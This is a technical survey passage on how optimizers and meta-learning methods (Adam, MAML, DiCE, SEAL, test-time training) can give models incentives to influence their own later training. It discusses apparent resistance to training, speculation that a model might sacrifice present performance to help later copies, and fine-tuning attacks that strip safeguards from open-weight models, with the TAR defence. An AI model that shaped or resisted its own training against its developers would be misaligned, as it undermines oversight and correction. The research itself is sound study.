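Most large language models are not trained with plain SGD but with variants of Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, repeat the backward error analysis for it. For most of a typical full-batch run, the term added to the loss is approximately

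(η/2) [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ‖∇L‖₁.

Here β and ρ set how slowly Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square decay, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Usually ρ is larger than β, so the bracket is negative. Adam then opposes reductions in the gradient's size, whereas plain gradient descent promotes them. The sign reverses when the gradients are small compared with the constant Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero, which can happen late in training.

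With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1999 = −1980. At a learning rate of 0.001, the coefficient is about −0.99, which is large enough to make it doubtful that an expansion in small learning rates is accurate at these settings. Cattaneo and colleagues nevertheless found that image classifiers trained with full-batch Adam generalized worse when the predicted term was stronger. Results about plain SGD therefore can't be assumed to hold for models trained with Adam.

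Further terms appear when two learners with parameters φ and θ train at once, each on its own loss. Gradient flow takes into account at every instant that each learner's gradient changes as the other moves. With simultaneous steps of finite length, each learner responds only after the other has moved. In the equations that Rosca and Deisenroth give, the correction to the first learner's flow is

−(η/4)∇‖∇L₁‖² − (η/2)Cg₂.

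In this formula, L₁ is the first learner's loss, and both derivatives in the first term are with respect to φ. The vector g₂ is the gradient the second learner follows, and C is the matrix of second derivatives that measures how the first learner's gradient changes with θ. The first term is the familiar penalty on the learner's own gradient, and the second is an interaction term.

The effect of the interaction term depends on the game. If the two losses are identical, the term favours a smaller gradient for the other learner. If one learner's loss is the other's gain, it favours a larger gradient, which can make training unstable. A method that deliberately shapes another learner starts instead from how that learner's update depends on one's own parameters.

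### Learning which sources to believe

If SGD favours parameters at which some training examples help with others, a model might learn to learn more from certain kinds of text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. In questions about 4,000 famous people, they replaced most of the names with random strings, so a training question might ask what "xyz" did and give "queen" as the answer. Other training documents defined these aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag (also a random string), an alias and a name, such as Cleopatra's.

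Each definition had one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the second never did. To use a definition, the model had to connect it with questions in separate documents. In a second stage of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. On the test questions, an answer was correct if it matched the new definition, whichever tag the definition had.

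The model answered questions better when they involved aliases defined with the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so it hadn't just learned to reproduce one kind better. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the first stage had changed how the model responded to later updates, and they call this implicit meta-learning.

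They describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs with different random seeds. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable in Pythia models at one billion parameters, and it grew as the tags became more reliable. The effect disappeared for most word orders that didn't put the name last. A weak version appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier showed a similar effect.

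Some results fit less well. When asked for names, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one, and the paper doesn't explain why. T5, a model with a different architecture, showed the effect on the questions about people but not on a second set about films, books and other works. All the data were artificial, and the paper leaves reproducing the effect on the kind of data that real language models use to later work.

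### Why the cause is uncertain

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage moved the model to parameters where the gradient of a reliably tagged definition points in a similar direction to the gradients of the questions about it. An update on such a definition would then also improve the model's answers to those questions. For unreliable definitions, this alignment would be harmful during the first stage because it would push the model towards wrong answers.

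To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradients for the new aliases before the model had trained on any of them. The cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both gradients to the same length) was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, and so was the plain inner product. But the squared distance between the gradients showed no difference, or a slight one in the wrong direction. They attribute this to the greater length of the gradients for the reliable tag. However, Smith's penalty reduces the spread of gradients, which is measured by squared distances, so the measure closest to that theory does not support it.

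They also varied the batch size, because the penalty on disagreement should weaken as batches grow. Implicit meta-learning weakened with larger batches and effectively vanished when one batch held nearly all the data. But the model's general performance also fell, so the cause could have been poorer learning overall. In a smaller model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size. Neither Smith's nor Cattaneo's derivation covers Adafactor, the adaptive optimizer related to Adam that the experiments mainly used.

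Another possible explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only those from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a simple classifier to read the tag from the model's internal activity while it processed a question. The classifier failed for the standard word order, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. It might still have learned to retrieve definitions only from where it stores the reliable ones. The researchers think gradient alignment is part of the mechanism but leave open what produces it.

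### Whether these terms reward influence

The inner-product term describes how an update on some data changes performance on other data, so it belongs to the parameter route. It resembles the η term in the derivative over the whole of training, which accounts for how the present parameters affect the result of the next update. MAML has a term of this kind, η²H₁g₂, which comes from differentiating the second loss through the first update. But two SGD steps contain only η²H₂g₁, which arises because the learner computes the second gradient after taking the first step.

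The two terms have the same average only if the minibatches are interchangeable, as shuffled training examples are. Successive episodes often aren't. In the game against one's own past, the first round affects the reward in the second, but not the reverse. So the argument that SGD imitates MAML fails in just the kind of case where a cross-episode incentive could exist. The modified loss of Rosca and Deisenroth also depends on an earlier gradient that it holds constant, so parameters get no credit for changing that gradient. Even gradient flow contains the inner-product term, although it follows only the current slope at every moment.

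The expansion also takes the data as given. In reinforcement learning, expanding the second episode's expected gradient includes the parameters' effect on the agent's behaviour within that episode. But the expansion never multiplies the second episode's return by the first episode's score function, so the first episode's behaviour gets no credit for changing the later data or the world.

In the game, the average update with one-round episodes always points towards defection. Second-order terms describe how the size of this update changes from one update to the next, so they can speed up or slow the drift towards defection but can't reverse it. If cooperating and defecting earned the same reward within a round, the average update and the second-order terms derived from it would both be zero.

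In a larger model, these terms may still determine which of several solutions with the same reward training reaches, as they did with the pairs of a and b. For plain SGD, they then favour solutions with small gradients. Parameters with small gradients also change little if training continues on the same data. An observer might mistake this for resistance to training, although no later reward has reinforced it.

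Implicit meta-learning is a clearer case of influence on later training, because the first stage of training changed what the model learned in the second. But results from the second stage never affected the updates in the first. The model could acquire this way of learning because reliable sources were useful during the first stage.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a more speculative concern about what a model might come to believe in this way. Some texts recommend functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with agents like itself. A model that adopted this advice might accept worse performance on the present example to make future examples easier for its later copies to predict, even though training rewarded it only for the present one. The incentive would then come from the model's own reasoning rather than from the optimizer.

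## Differentiating through a learner's own update

In ordinary SGD, the second gradient depends on where the first step led, but no gradient flows back through that step to the starting parameters. Methods that differentiate through the update add this gradient. The best known is MAML, the meta-learning method from the previous section. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced it to find initial parameters from which one or a few gradient steps on a small amount of data give good performance on a new task.

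### One inner step, one outer gradient

Let ℓ be the loss that the inner step lowers and L the loss that the outer loop measures afterwards. The inner step is θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ), and the outer loop minimizes F(θ) = L(θ′). By the chain rule,

∇F(θ) = (I − ηH)∇L(θ′) = ∇L(θ′) − ηH∇L(θ′),

where H is the Hessian of the inner loss at θ. The identity part, ∇L(θ′), would be there even if the step were a fixed vector that had nothing to do with θ, because parameters persist. The Hessian part, −ηH∇L(θ′), is there because shifting θ also changes the step.

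MAML samples a batch of tasks and takes an inner step on each, starting from the same θ. It then measures the loss of each set of adapted parameters on fresh data from the same task, sums these losses, and takes a gradient step on θ to reduce the sum. Finn and colleagues describe this as a gradient through a gradient. The software doesn't need to build H, because one extra backward pass gives the product of H with a vector. With several inner steps, the gradient contains one factor of the form I − ηH for each step.

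First-order MAML keeps only the identity part of the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes this as assuming that the derivative is I.

MAML discards the adapted parameters after each outer update and starts again from the new θ. Its gradient therefore includes θ's effect on the inner steps but not on later outer updates, just as REINFORCE's gradient omits effects on later training. Any incentive to influence future training under MAML is limited to the inner steps that the outer loop differentiates through.

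### When looking ahead changes nothing

Suppose the inner and outer losses are the same smooth function f, computed on the same fixed data. At a stationary point θ*, the gradient of f is zero, so the inner step goes nowhere and θ′ = θ*. The outer gradient is then

∇F(θ*) = (I − ηH)∇f(θ*) = 0.

Every stationary point of f is therefore also a stationary point of F, whatever the step size. The same holds for any number of inner steps, because none of them moves a learner that starts at a stationary point.

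Minima of f are also minima of F in all but one special case. If f has curvature λ along one of the Hessian's principal directions at θ*, F has curvature λ(1 − ηλ)² in that direction. This has the same sign as λ unless ηλ is exactly 1, in which case the inner step cancels small displacements in that direction and F is flat to second order. F has no additional stationary points if η is less than 1 divided by the largest absolute curvature of f anywhere. I − ηH is then invertible, so ∇F(θ) = 0 requires ∇f(θ′) = 0. This means a gradient step from θ′ ends at θ′, as does the step from θ. Steps this short can't take two different points to the same place, so θ equals θ′ and is already a stationary point of f.

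The result covers where training can stop, but not the path it takes or how far the learner gets. Suppose f has curvatures 9 and 1 in two directions, so its slopes are 9 and 1 per unit of distance from the minimum. With η = 0.1, the corresponding slopes of F are 0.09 and 0.81. The outer loop works mainly on the direction with curvature 1, because the inner step will deal with the other. If the outer loop stops early, training on F leaves the learner at a different point than training on f. Even after full training, the two may reach different minima if f has several.

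Several tasks can move the resting point itself. Suppose one task has loss 9(θ − 1)²/2 and another has loss (θ + 1)²/2. A step of size 0.1 on the first task removes 90% of the distance to its minimum, while a step on the second removes only 10%. Three methods then settle at three different values of θ:

| Method | θ | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training on both tasks** | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.31 |
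| **First-order MAML** | 0 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
| **MAML** | −0.8 | 14.60 | 0.16 |

MAML settles near the minimum of the task that is slow to learn, even though this makes the present loss eight times as high, because a single step will remove most of that loss. First-order MAML ends up halfway, because it still computes its gradients after the inner step.

*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) works out the error that the first-order version introduces and the conditions under which it does not harm convergence. Most evidence for this shortcut comes from supervised learning with few examples. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) notes that such evidence is lacking in more complex reinforcement learning. Its method starts with second derivatives, because outer training can be unstable early on, then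 switches to the first-order version.

Besides unfinished learning and multiple tasks, a difference between the inner and outer objectives can create an incentive to influence future training, as can a learner's influence on its own data.

### An outer loop that makes a learner respond less

A learner with two parameters, x and y, can show the effects of different objectives. Inner training lowers the loss y²x²/2, which pulls x towards 0. The outer loop maximizes −(x − 1)²/2, measured after one inner step, so it rewards the learner for having x close to 1. Both parameters start at 1, and the step size is 0.1.

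The slope of the inner loss is xy² in x and x²y in y. Both equal 1 at the start, so the inner step moves each parameter to 0.9. At the new point, the outer objective has slope 0.1 in x and 0 in y, since y doesn't appear in it. The inner Hessian at the start has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying it by the outer slopes and by −0.1 gives the Hessian part:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity part** | 0.10 | 0 |
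| **Hessian part** | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| **Outer gradient** | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The outer loop therefore lowers y, although y has no direct effect on the outer objective. The inner step changes x to x(1 − 0.1y²), so y determines how much of x the step removes. At y = 1 the step removes 10%, and at y = 0 it removes nothing. Lowering y makes x respond less to training.

The inner step also lowers y, but MAML discards that change, so any lasting fall in y comes from the outer gradient. Under first-order MAML, y would stay at 1. The direction of the effect depends on the outer objective. If the outer loop rewarded having x at 0, the gradient in y would be +0.18, and the outer loop would make x more responsive.

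The gradient in x is more than four times as large as the gradient in y, and changing x is an easier way to satisfy the outer objective. If the outer loop follows its gradient in small steps, it stops at about x = 1.105 and y = 0.976. Most of the change is in x, which starts high enough that the inner step brings it down to 1, while the learner becomes only slightly less responsive. If the designer fixed x at 1 and let the outer loop change only y, y would keep falling towards 0. An incentive to resist training may therefore produce very little resistance if compensating in advance is easier.

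Some systems contain parameters like y on purpose. In *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019), a separate confidence network weights the adaptation step of a stereo vision network. The confidence network gets its only training signal through that step, so the first-order approximation can't train it.

### When the policy collects the data

In the reinforcement learning version of MAML, the agent runs several episodes with θ, takes an inner policy-gradient step on them, and then runs new episodes with θ′. The outer loop counts only the return of the new episodes. θ also affects which episodes the inner step learns from. For example, an agent that must find out which corner of a room holds a reward can learn little from episodes spent in one corner.

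The derivative of the inner step now includes the Hessian of the expected return. If S is an episode's score, p its probability and G its return, this Hessian is

E[G∇²log p] + E[G S Sᵀ].

The first term, the parameter route, measures how a change in θ alters the step computed from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The second, the data route, measures how a change in θ alters which episodes occur.

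The original MAML code computed only the first term. Like REINFORCE, it used a surrogate, G log p, which treats the recorded returns and actions as constants. Differentiating this surrogate once gives the right gradient on average, but differentiating it again gives only the first term, G∇²log p.

The error occurs even in a one-step task. Suppose that with probability θ an agent takes an action that earns a reward of 1, and otherwise it receives 0. Its expected return is θ, so the second derivative is 0. At θ = 0.5, the two terms of that derivative are −2 and +2, but the surrogate yields only the −2. With a step size of 0.1, the software then computes the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ as 0.8, while the derivative of the expected θ′ is 1.

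In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that differentiating the first-order estimator again, as Finn and colleagues had done, loses terms. In *ProMP*, Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that the original MAML implementation therefore gave behaviour before the update no credit for the data it collected. They consider MAML theoretically sound and attribute the mistake to the code. Anyone who read only the written objective would have wrongly concluded that the software rewarded an agent for collecting useful training data.

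### Restoring the missing credit

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, restore the credit in a method they call E-MAML. They write the probability of the early episodes explicitly into the outer objective and apply the product rule. The result is MAML's original term plus a second one,

E[G₂S₁],

in which G₂ is the return after the update and S₁ the score of the episodes before it. This is the term for the data and environment routes in the derivative over the whole of training. (MAML starts the later episodes afresh, so only the data route remains.) The return of the early episodes doesn't appear in the new term, so an agent loses nothing by scoring badly at first if this leads to a better update.

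Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML in Krazy World, a grid of tiles that may give a reward, restore energy, block the way or kill the agent. Tile colours and the effects of the controls change from task to task, so the agent must learn them each time. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and was the most consistent at visiting every type of tile, but MAML eventually reached a comparable score. In a set of mazes, MAML typically learned only to avoid hitting walls, while E-MAML sometimes found the goal. Stadie and colleagues call it an open question whether the extra term works by encouraging exploration, as they first thought.

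They also tried a simpler version for agents with a recurrent network, which adapt through the network's memory rather than through parameter changes. This version ignores the rewards of the exploratory episodes when computing the gradient, and it had the best final score in Krazy World. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring these rewards makes rewards sparser, though that may be worthwhile when chasing immediate reward would prevent useful exploration.

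E-MAML multiplies the score of an early episode by the whole later return, much of which may have nothing to do with that episode. Rothfuss and colleagues show that the full gradient of MAML's objective gives more specific credit. For one early and one later episode, it contains

ηS₁[(G₁S₁) · (G₂S₂)].

Here G₁S₁ is the early episode's contribution to the inner step, and G₂S₂ is the direction that would raise the later return. The early episode becomes more likely if these point the same way. An episode with a return of zero gets no credit here because it contributes nothing to a plain REINFORCE step, but E-MAML may still credit it.

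DiCE lets standard software compute this gradient. Foerster and colleagues multiply each reward by

exp(c − stop(c)),

where c is the summed log-probability of the actions that could have influenced the reward, and stop(c) is the same number with a stop-gradient on it. The factor always has the value 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged, but its derivative is the score. Further differentiation keeps producing the terms that the surrogate loses. In the one-step task, the factor for the rewarded action is θ/stop(θ), which has a second derivative of 0, as it should. Foerster and colleagues prove that the expected derivatives are correct at every order.

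They also give an example in which a wrong second derivative keeps Newton's method from converging. The objective is 1 + θ − 2θ², which is highest at θ = 1/4 and has a second derivative of −4. Repeatedly constructing surrogates, a more careful method than differentiating one surrogate twice, still gives −2. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative to choose its step. With −4 it reaches 1/4 in one step, but with −2 it overshoots and alternates between two points on either side of 1/4, such as 0.1 and 0.4.

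### Correct on average, but noisy

DiCE gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate may be far off. Its factor for a reward late in an episode includes the probabilities of all the actions so far, which makes the second derivatives noisy. Rothfuss and colleagues propose a low-variance curvature (LVC) estimator that gives each action its own factor and multiplies it by the rewards from that step onwards. LVC is biased because it leaves out the part of the Hessian that describes how θ changes an action's value through the agent's later actions in the same episode. Under certain conditions, this bias disappears near a local optimum. The complete method, ProMP, combines LVC with limits on how far each outer update can move the policy.

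| Method | Credit for collecting data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Original MAML code** | None | Omits the data route |
| **E-MAML** | Later return as a whole | Noisy |
| **DiCE** | Full, correct on average | Very noisy |
| **LVC (in ProMP)** | Most of it | Biased |

Rothfuss and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated walking tasks, averaging over at least three random seeds. In the three environments where they measured noise, the standard deviation of DiCE's outer gradient was on average 60% higher than LVC's, so a learner using DiCE would need about two and a half times as many samples for the same precision. When all four estimators used the same plain outer optimizer, LVC consistently learned best and DiCE learned slowly. MAML and E-MAML did about equally well, which Rothfuss and colleagues take as a sign that E-MAML's form of credit is ineffective.

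Walking tasks may not be the best test of this kind of credit. One of the six used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, which Stadie and colleagues consider a weak benchmark because an agent can learn it in a few gradient steps from a random start. Rothfuss and colleagues also used a task that requires searching, in which the agent must find which of four corners holds the reward and gets no signal until it comes close to the right one. After three inner steps, the MAML agent failed to reach the goal. The E-MAML agent searched along long, random paths and then narrowly missed it. The LVC agent learned to visit all four corners and solved the task.

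*Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) later compared these methods on a similar task, with less favourable results for ProMP, which ended slightly below a variant with a better estimate of the Hessian. MAML and E-MAML learned quickly but became unstable. DiCE again did badly, and the paper suggests that bias may be the cause, whereas Rothfuss and colleagues attribute it to noise. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) introduces an estimator that can use a critic and lets the designer choose how much bias to accept to reduce noise.

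*MAME* (Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara, 2019) argues that a single policy may be unable to switch from searching to exploiting what it has found in only a few gradient steps. It uses one policy to collect data and another to act on what the inner step learns from that data. The outer objective counts only the second policy's return, so it rewards the first policy only for its effect on the second's training. DiCE's gradients for the first policy were so noisy that training became unstable, and the researchers had to subtract a learned estimate of the expected credit.

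In all these methods, whether an agent has an incentive to influence its training data depends on the estimator as well as the objective. Even with a correct estimator, noise may keep the agent from learning to act on the incentive.

### Equal answers, unequal learning

An outer loop can favour responsive or unresponsive parameters only if learners differ in how strongly they respond to a gradient step, and learners that currently behave identically can differ in this way. In the abx model from the previous section, a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same predictions. A small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², so the second pair responds about 50 times as strongly.

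In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) found that copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, differed in how fast they learned a later task. He trained pairs of identical copies on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and seldom for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights, removed differences in scale of the kind just described, and trained both copies on a version of the game with new answer symbols.

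The copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their twins, averaged over the measurements during training, and they improved more in all eight pairs. The twins had caught up after 16 updates, so the copies differed in how fast they learned, not in what they could eventually learn. On two of the four answer sequences tested, the faster copies started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind but led by 9.66 and 12.21 points after four updates. On those sequences, the slower learners would have scored higher in an evaluation before the new training.

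The twins had also practised different answers in the first game, which could explain much of the difference. In a second experiment, Schulz gave both twins the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards, and varied only whether the rewards depended on the answers. The twins whose rewards did depend on the answers gained 8.67 points more on a different task over the first eight updates, and led in all 16 pairs. However, they had started 2.92 points ahead, and Schulz notes that a higher start can affect how fast the probability of a correct answer rises.

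For the first experiment, Schulz separated these influences using a linear approximation of each copy. Swapping the part that describes how a training step changes the answers between copies reversed the predicted advantage, while the starting answers alone produced almost no advantage. Before the second round of training, this difference was in the weights but didn't reliably show in the answers.

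Schulz used two small models, trained only part of their weights, and tested them on artificial games. Schulz did not train for faster learning, and no outer loop scored the copies on the later task. The difference in learning speed was a by-product of updates that used only current rewards. An outer loop that did score the copies on the later task could optimize for this difference, which a standard evaluation could miss.

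## Language models trained on their performance after an update

Schulz's small models differed in how quickly they learned a new task, but nothing in their training rewarded that difference. Other researchers have built outer loops that reward language models for how they perform after an update. The update may help a model remember a long text, teach it facts from notes it wrote itself, or simulate an attack that its weights should withstand. Some outer loops credit the starting weights for the result, while others credit the text that the model writes.

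### Training on the text while reading it

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens. With full attention, the computation per new token grows with the length of the text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead let the model keep training on the text as it reads, so that its weights store some information from earlier in the text.

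Their toy version has no attention at all, so the model predicts each token from the one before it and remembers nothing earlier. To give it a memory, they have it take a gradient step after each prediction:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁),

where W stands for the weights and ℓₜ is the loss on token t. The model predicts each token before it learns from it, so it never trains on an answer in advance.

The usual way to choose the initial weights W₀ is to minimize the average of ℓₜ(W₀), as though the weights would never change. Tandon and colleagues minimize the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), the loss the model actually has when it reaches each token. For a text with two predictions, the gradients (leaving out the factor of 1/2) are

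usual: ∇ℓ₁(W₀) + ∇ℓ₂(W₀)

end-to-end: ∇ℓ₁(W₀) + (I − ηH₁)∇ℓ₂(W₁),

where H₁ is the Hessian of the first loss at W₀. The factor I − ηH₁ is the one from MAML. It gives the initial weights credit for how the first step changes the second prediction. Unlike MAML's outer loss, this one also counts performance before any update, because the model makes its first prediction with W₀.

On texts of 128 tokens, updating a model with the usual initial weights barely improved its performance. With initial weights trained end to end, the same architecture and the same kind of inner step came close to the performance of a transformer with full attention. Almost all of the benefit of updating therefore depended on preparing the initial weights for it.

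The full method restores attention but limits it to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. It makes one update per 1,000 tokens and changes only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network. Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, the largest on 164 billion tokens. In texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the largest model had a lower prediction loss than full attention by a steady margin, while two efficient alternatives, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as texts grew longer. The largest model also processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast as full attention. The updates lowered the loss more than the changes to the architecture did. At 760 million parameters, the loss was 2.805 with updates, 2.825 for the same architecture without them and 2.827 for full attention.

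Most of the advantage comes from the early part of a text, and some of it appears before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights that never change must be ready for every position in the text, while theirs only need to handle the next 1,000 tokens because later updates will prepare them for the rest. They offer this as an intuition, not a tested result. If it is right, training the weights to be updated changes how they behave even before an update, as in the earlier example where MAML settled near the task that was slow to learn.

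The memory is selective. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model retrieved it 6% of the time, while a model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time. The attention window covers about a sixteenth of a text that long, or 6%, so the updates seem to have added nothing to retrieval. The outer loss rewarded only prediction, and predicting ordinary text seldom requires recalling an arbitrary string from 100,000 tokens earlier.

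Differentiating through the updates also takes a lot of computation. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, although at 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. Most training uses short texts, and Tandon and colleagues call the slowdown a significant limitation. They propose starting from an ordinary pretrained model so that only a small part of the training needs the slower method.

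The incentive works through the parameter route, because the training text is fixed and the model's output can't change what it learns from next. It lasts only until the end of each text, when the weights reset to W₀. In use, a model that generates more than 1,000 tokens starts training on its own output. That output can then affect later updates through the data route, but the outer loop never optimized the model to use that route.

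### Rewarding a model for the training data it writes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, reward a model for using the data route. Their method, SEAL, has a model write its own training material, which they call a self-edit. For learning facts from a passage, it works as follows:

1. Pick a passage that comes with questions and answers.
2. Show the model the passage and have it write a self-edit, such as a list of the passage's implications.
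3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit.
4. Ask the copy the questions without showing it the passage.
5. Use its score as the reward, and train the original model to make well-rewarded self-edits more likely.

The gradient of the expected reward is approximately

E[r ∇log p(self-edit | passage)],

where r is the reward. Strictly, r also depends on the model's parameters, because the copy starts from them, but Zweiger and colleagues treat it as a constant. What remains has the form of E[G₂S₁] from the derivative over the whole of training: the score of earlier behaviour multiplied by a later return. The discarded part is the parameter route, which end-to-end test-time training keeps.

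Suppose the model writes two self-edits for a passage. A copy trained on the first answers four of five questions correctly, and a copy trained on the second answers two. SEAL can reinforce the first self-edit using only these scores, without differentiating through the fine-tuning update. A stop-gradient on the reward therefore does not remove the incentive to write influential training data.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two common policy-gradient algorithms, GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable. They switched to a simpler procedure in which they sampled several self-edits, kept the successful ones, and trained the model to imitate them. With rewards of 0 and 1, this still follows the policy-gradient formula, since a self-edit with a reward of 0 contributes nothing. In the experiments with passages, they kept the best of five self-edits. They tested every self-edit on a copy of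 the current model, because text that helped an earlier version learn might not help the current one.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage, after fine-tuning on either one passage or 200 together:

| Fine-tuning data | One passage | 200 passages |
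|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| **Passage alone** | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| **Passage and self-edits before SEAL training** | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| **Passage and text by GPT-4.1** | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| **Passage and self-edits after SEAL training** | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL training improved the model's self-edits by 7.3 points for one passage and 2.8 for 200. For one passage, SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was only 0.7 points. Asking for a long list of implications, without reinforcement learning, gave 49.3%, more than SEAL achieved with the standard prompt, so SEAL may work partly by teaching the model to write more. But two rounds of SEAL training improved the results for all five prompts tested, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. The best result was 55.6%, with a prompt to rewrite the passage in several ways.

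In another experiment, the self-edit controlled the update more directly. A model with 1 billion parameters had to solve puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. The model chose how to vary the example grids, which learning rate to use and how many times to train on the data. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. A configuration designed by people solved every puzzle. The experiment used only 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

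Computing each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages involved 750 such trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors.

The reward also depends only on the model's performance after a single update. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a series of passages to the same model, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Training had not rewarded it for writing self-edits that preserve older knowledge. The researchers suggest penalizing this forgetting, which would reward the model for its influence on more than the current passage.

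### Letting the model choose its own strategy

In SEAL, people write the prompt that tells the model what kind of training data to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also write these instructions and choose the fine-tuning settings. They reinforced both the instructions and the resulting training data when the updated copy of the model did well. In one version, the model could also consult an archive of the best and worst earlier instructions.

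The version without an archive never exceeded 29% accuracy. The version with an archive first set a learning rate so high that accuracy was 4.4%, then recovered to a peak of 45.1% after two rounds before declining to 36.5%. The best instructions written by people gave 50.3% before any outer training but only 40.7% after four rounds of it, even though that training rewarded the model for useful self-edits.

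Cheong and colleagues list several possible reasons. They fine-tuned the copies on the self-edits without the original passage, which SEAL's original experiments had included. They also kept training settings chosen for a different model, and Qwen3-8B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The search also narrowed quickly. With the archive, the average similarity between the five sets of instructions in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and the fine-tuning settings became the same in all five.

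### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance) that aims to prevent this. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard that disrupts its processing of hazardous material. An outer training loop then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the weights for 64 steps, and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text remain close to random guessing. Another term in the objective preserves the model's performance on harmless text.

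Differentiating through 64 updates of a model with 8 billion parameters would take a great deal of memory. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as

θ′ = θ + d(θ),

where d(θ) is the total change that the attack makes. They then use a straight-through approximation, which treats this change as a constant when taking derivatives. The derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is then I, as in first-order MAML.

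In the example with x and y, y set how strongly x responded to training, and the same shortcut left y unchanged. But parameters like y, which have no direct effect on the outer loss, are probably rare in a language model. Most weights that affect how the model learns also affect its predictions after the attack, so the outer loop can still find resistant weights, although with less information to guide it.

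The choice of outer loss also mattered. Earlier work rewarded the starting weights for a high loss on the attacker's training data. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered. This resembles the learner that moved x in advance and hardly changed y. Rewarding random-looking predictions eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

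They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 35.2% over 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for other defences and 70.5% for the undefended model. With the starting safeguard alone, accuracy was 61.6%, so most of the resistance came from the outer loop. Across the three subjects they tested, TAR reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% without TAR.

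The resistance depended on which attacks the outer loop had simulated. One kind of attack raised accuracy to 58.7% when training had left it out, but only to 29.7% when training had included it. Simulating longer attacks also made the resistance last longer. With 64 simulated steps, the defence held consistently for about 500 real steps, but by 1,000 the result varied with the order of the attacker's data. A software fault had initially hidden this variation by reusing data orders from training. *TamperBench* (2026) found that current defences added during the alignment stage of training largely fail under systematic stress testing.

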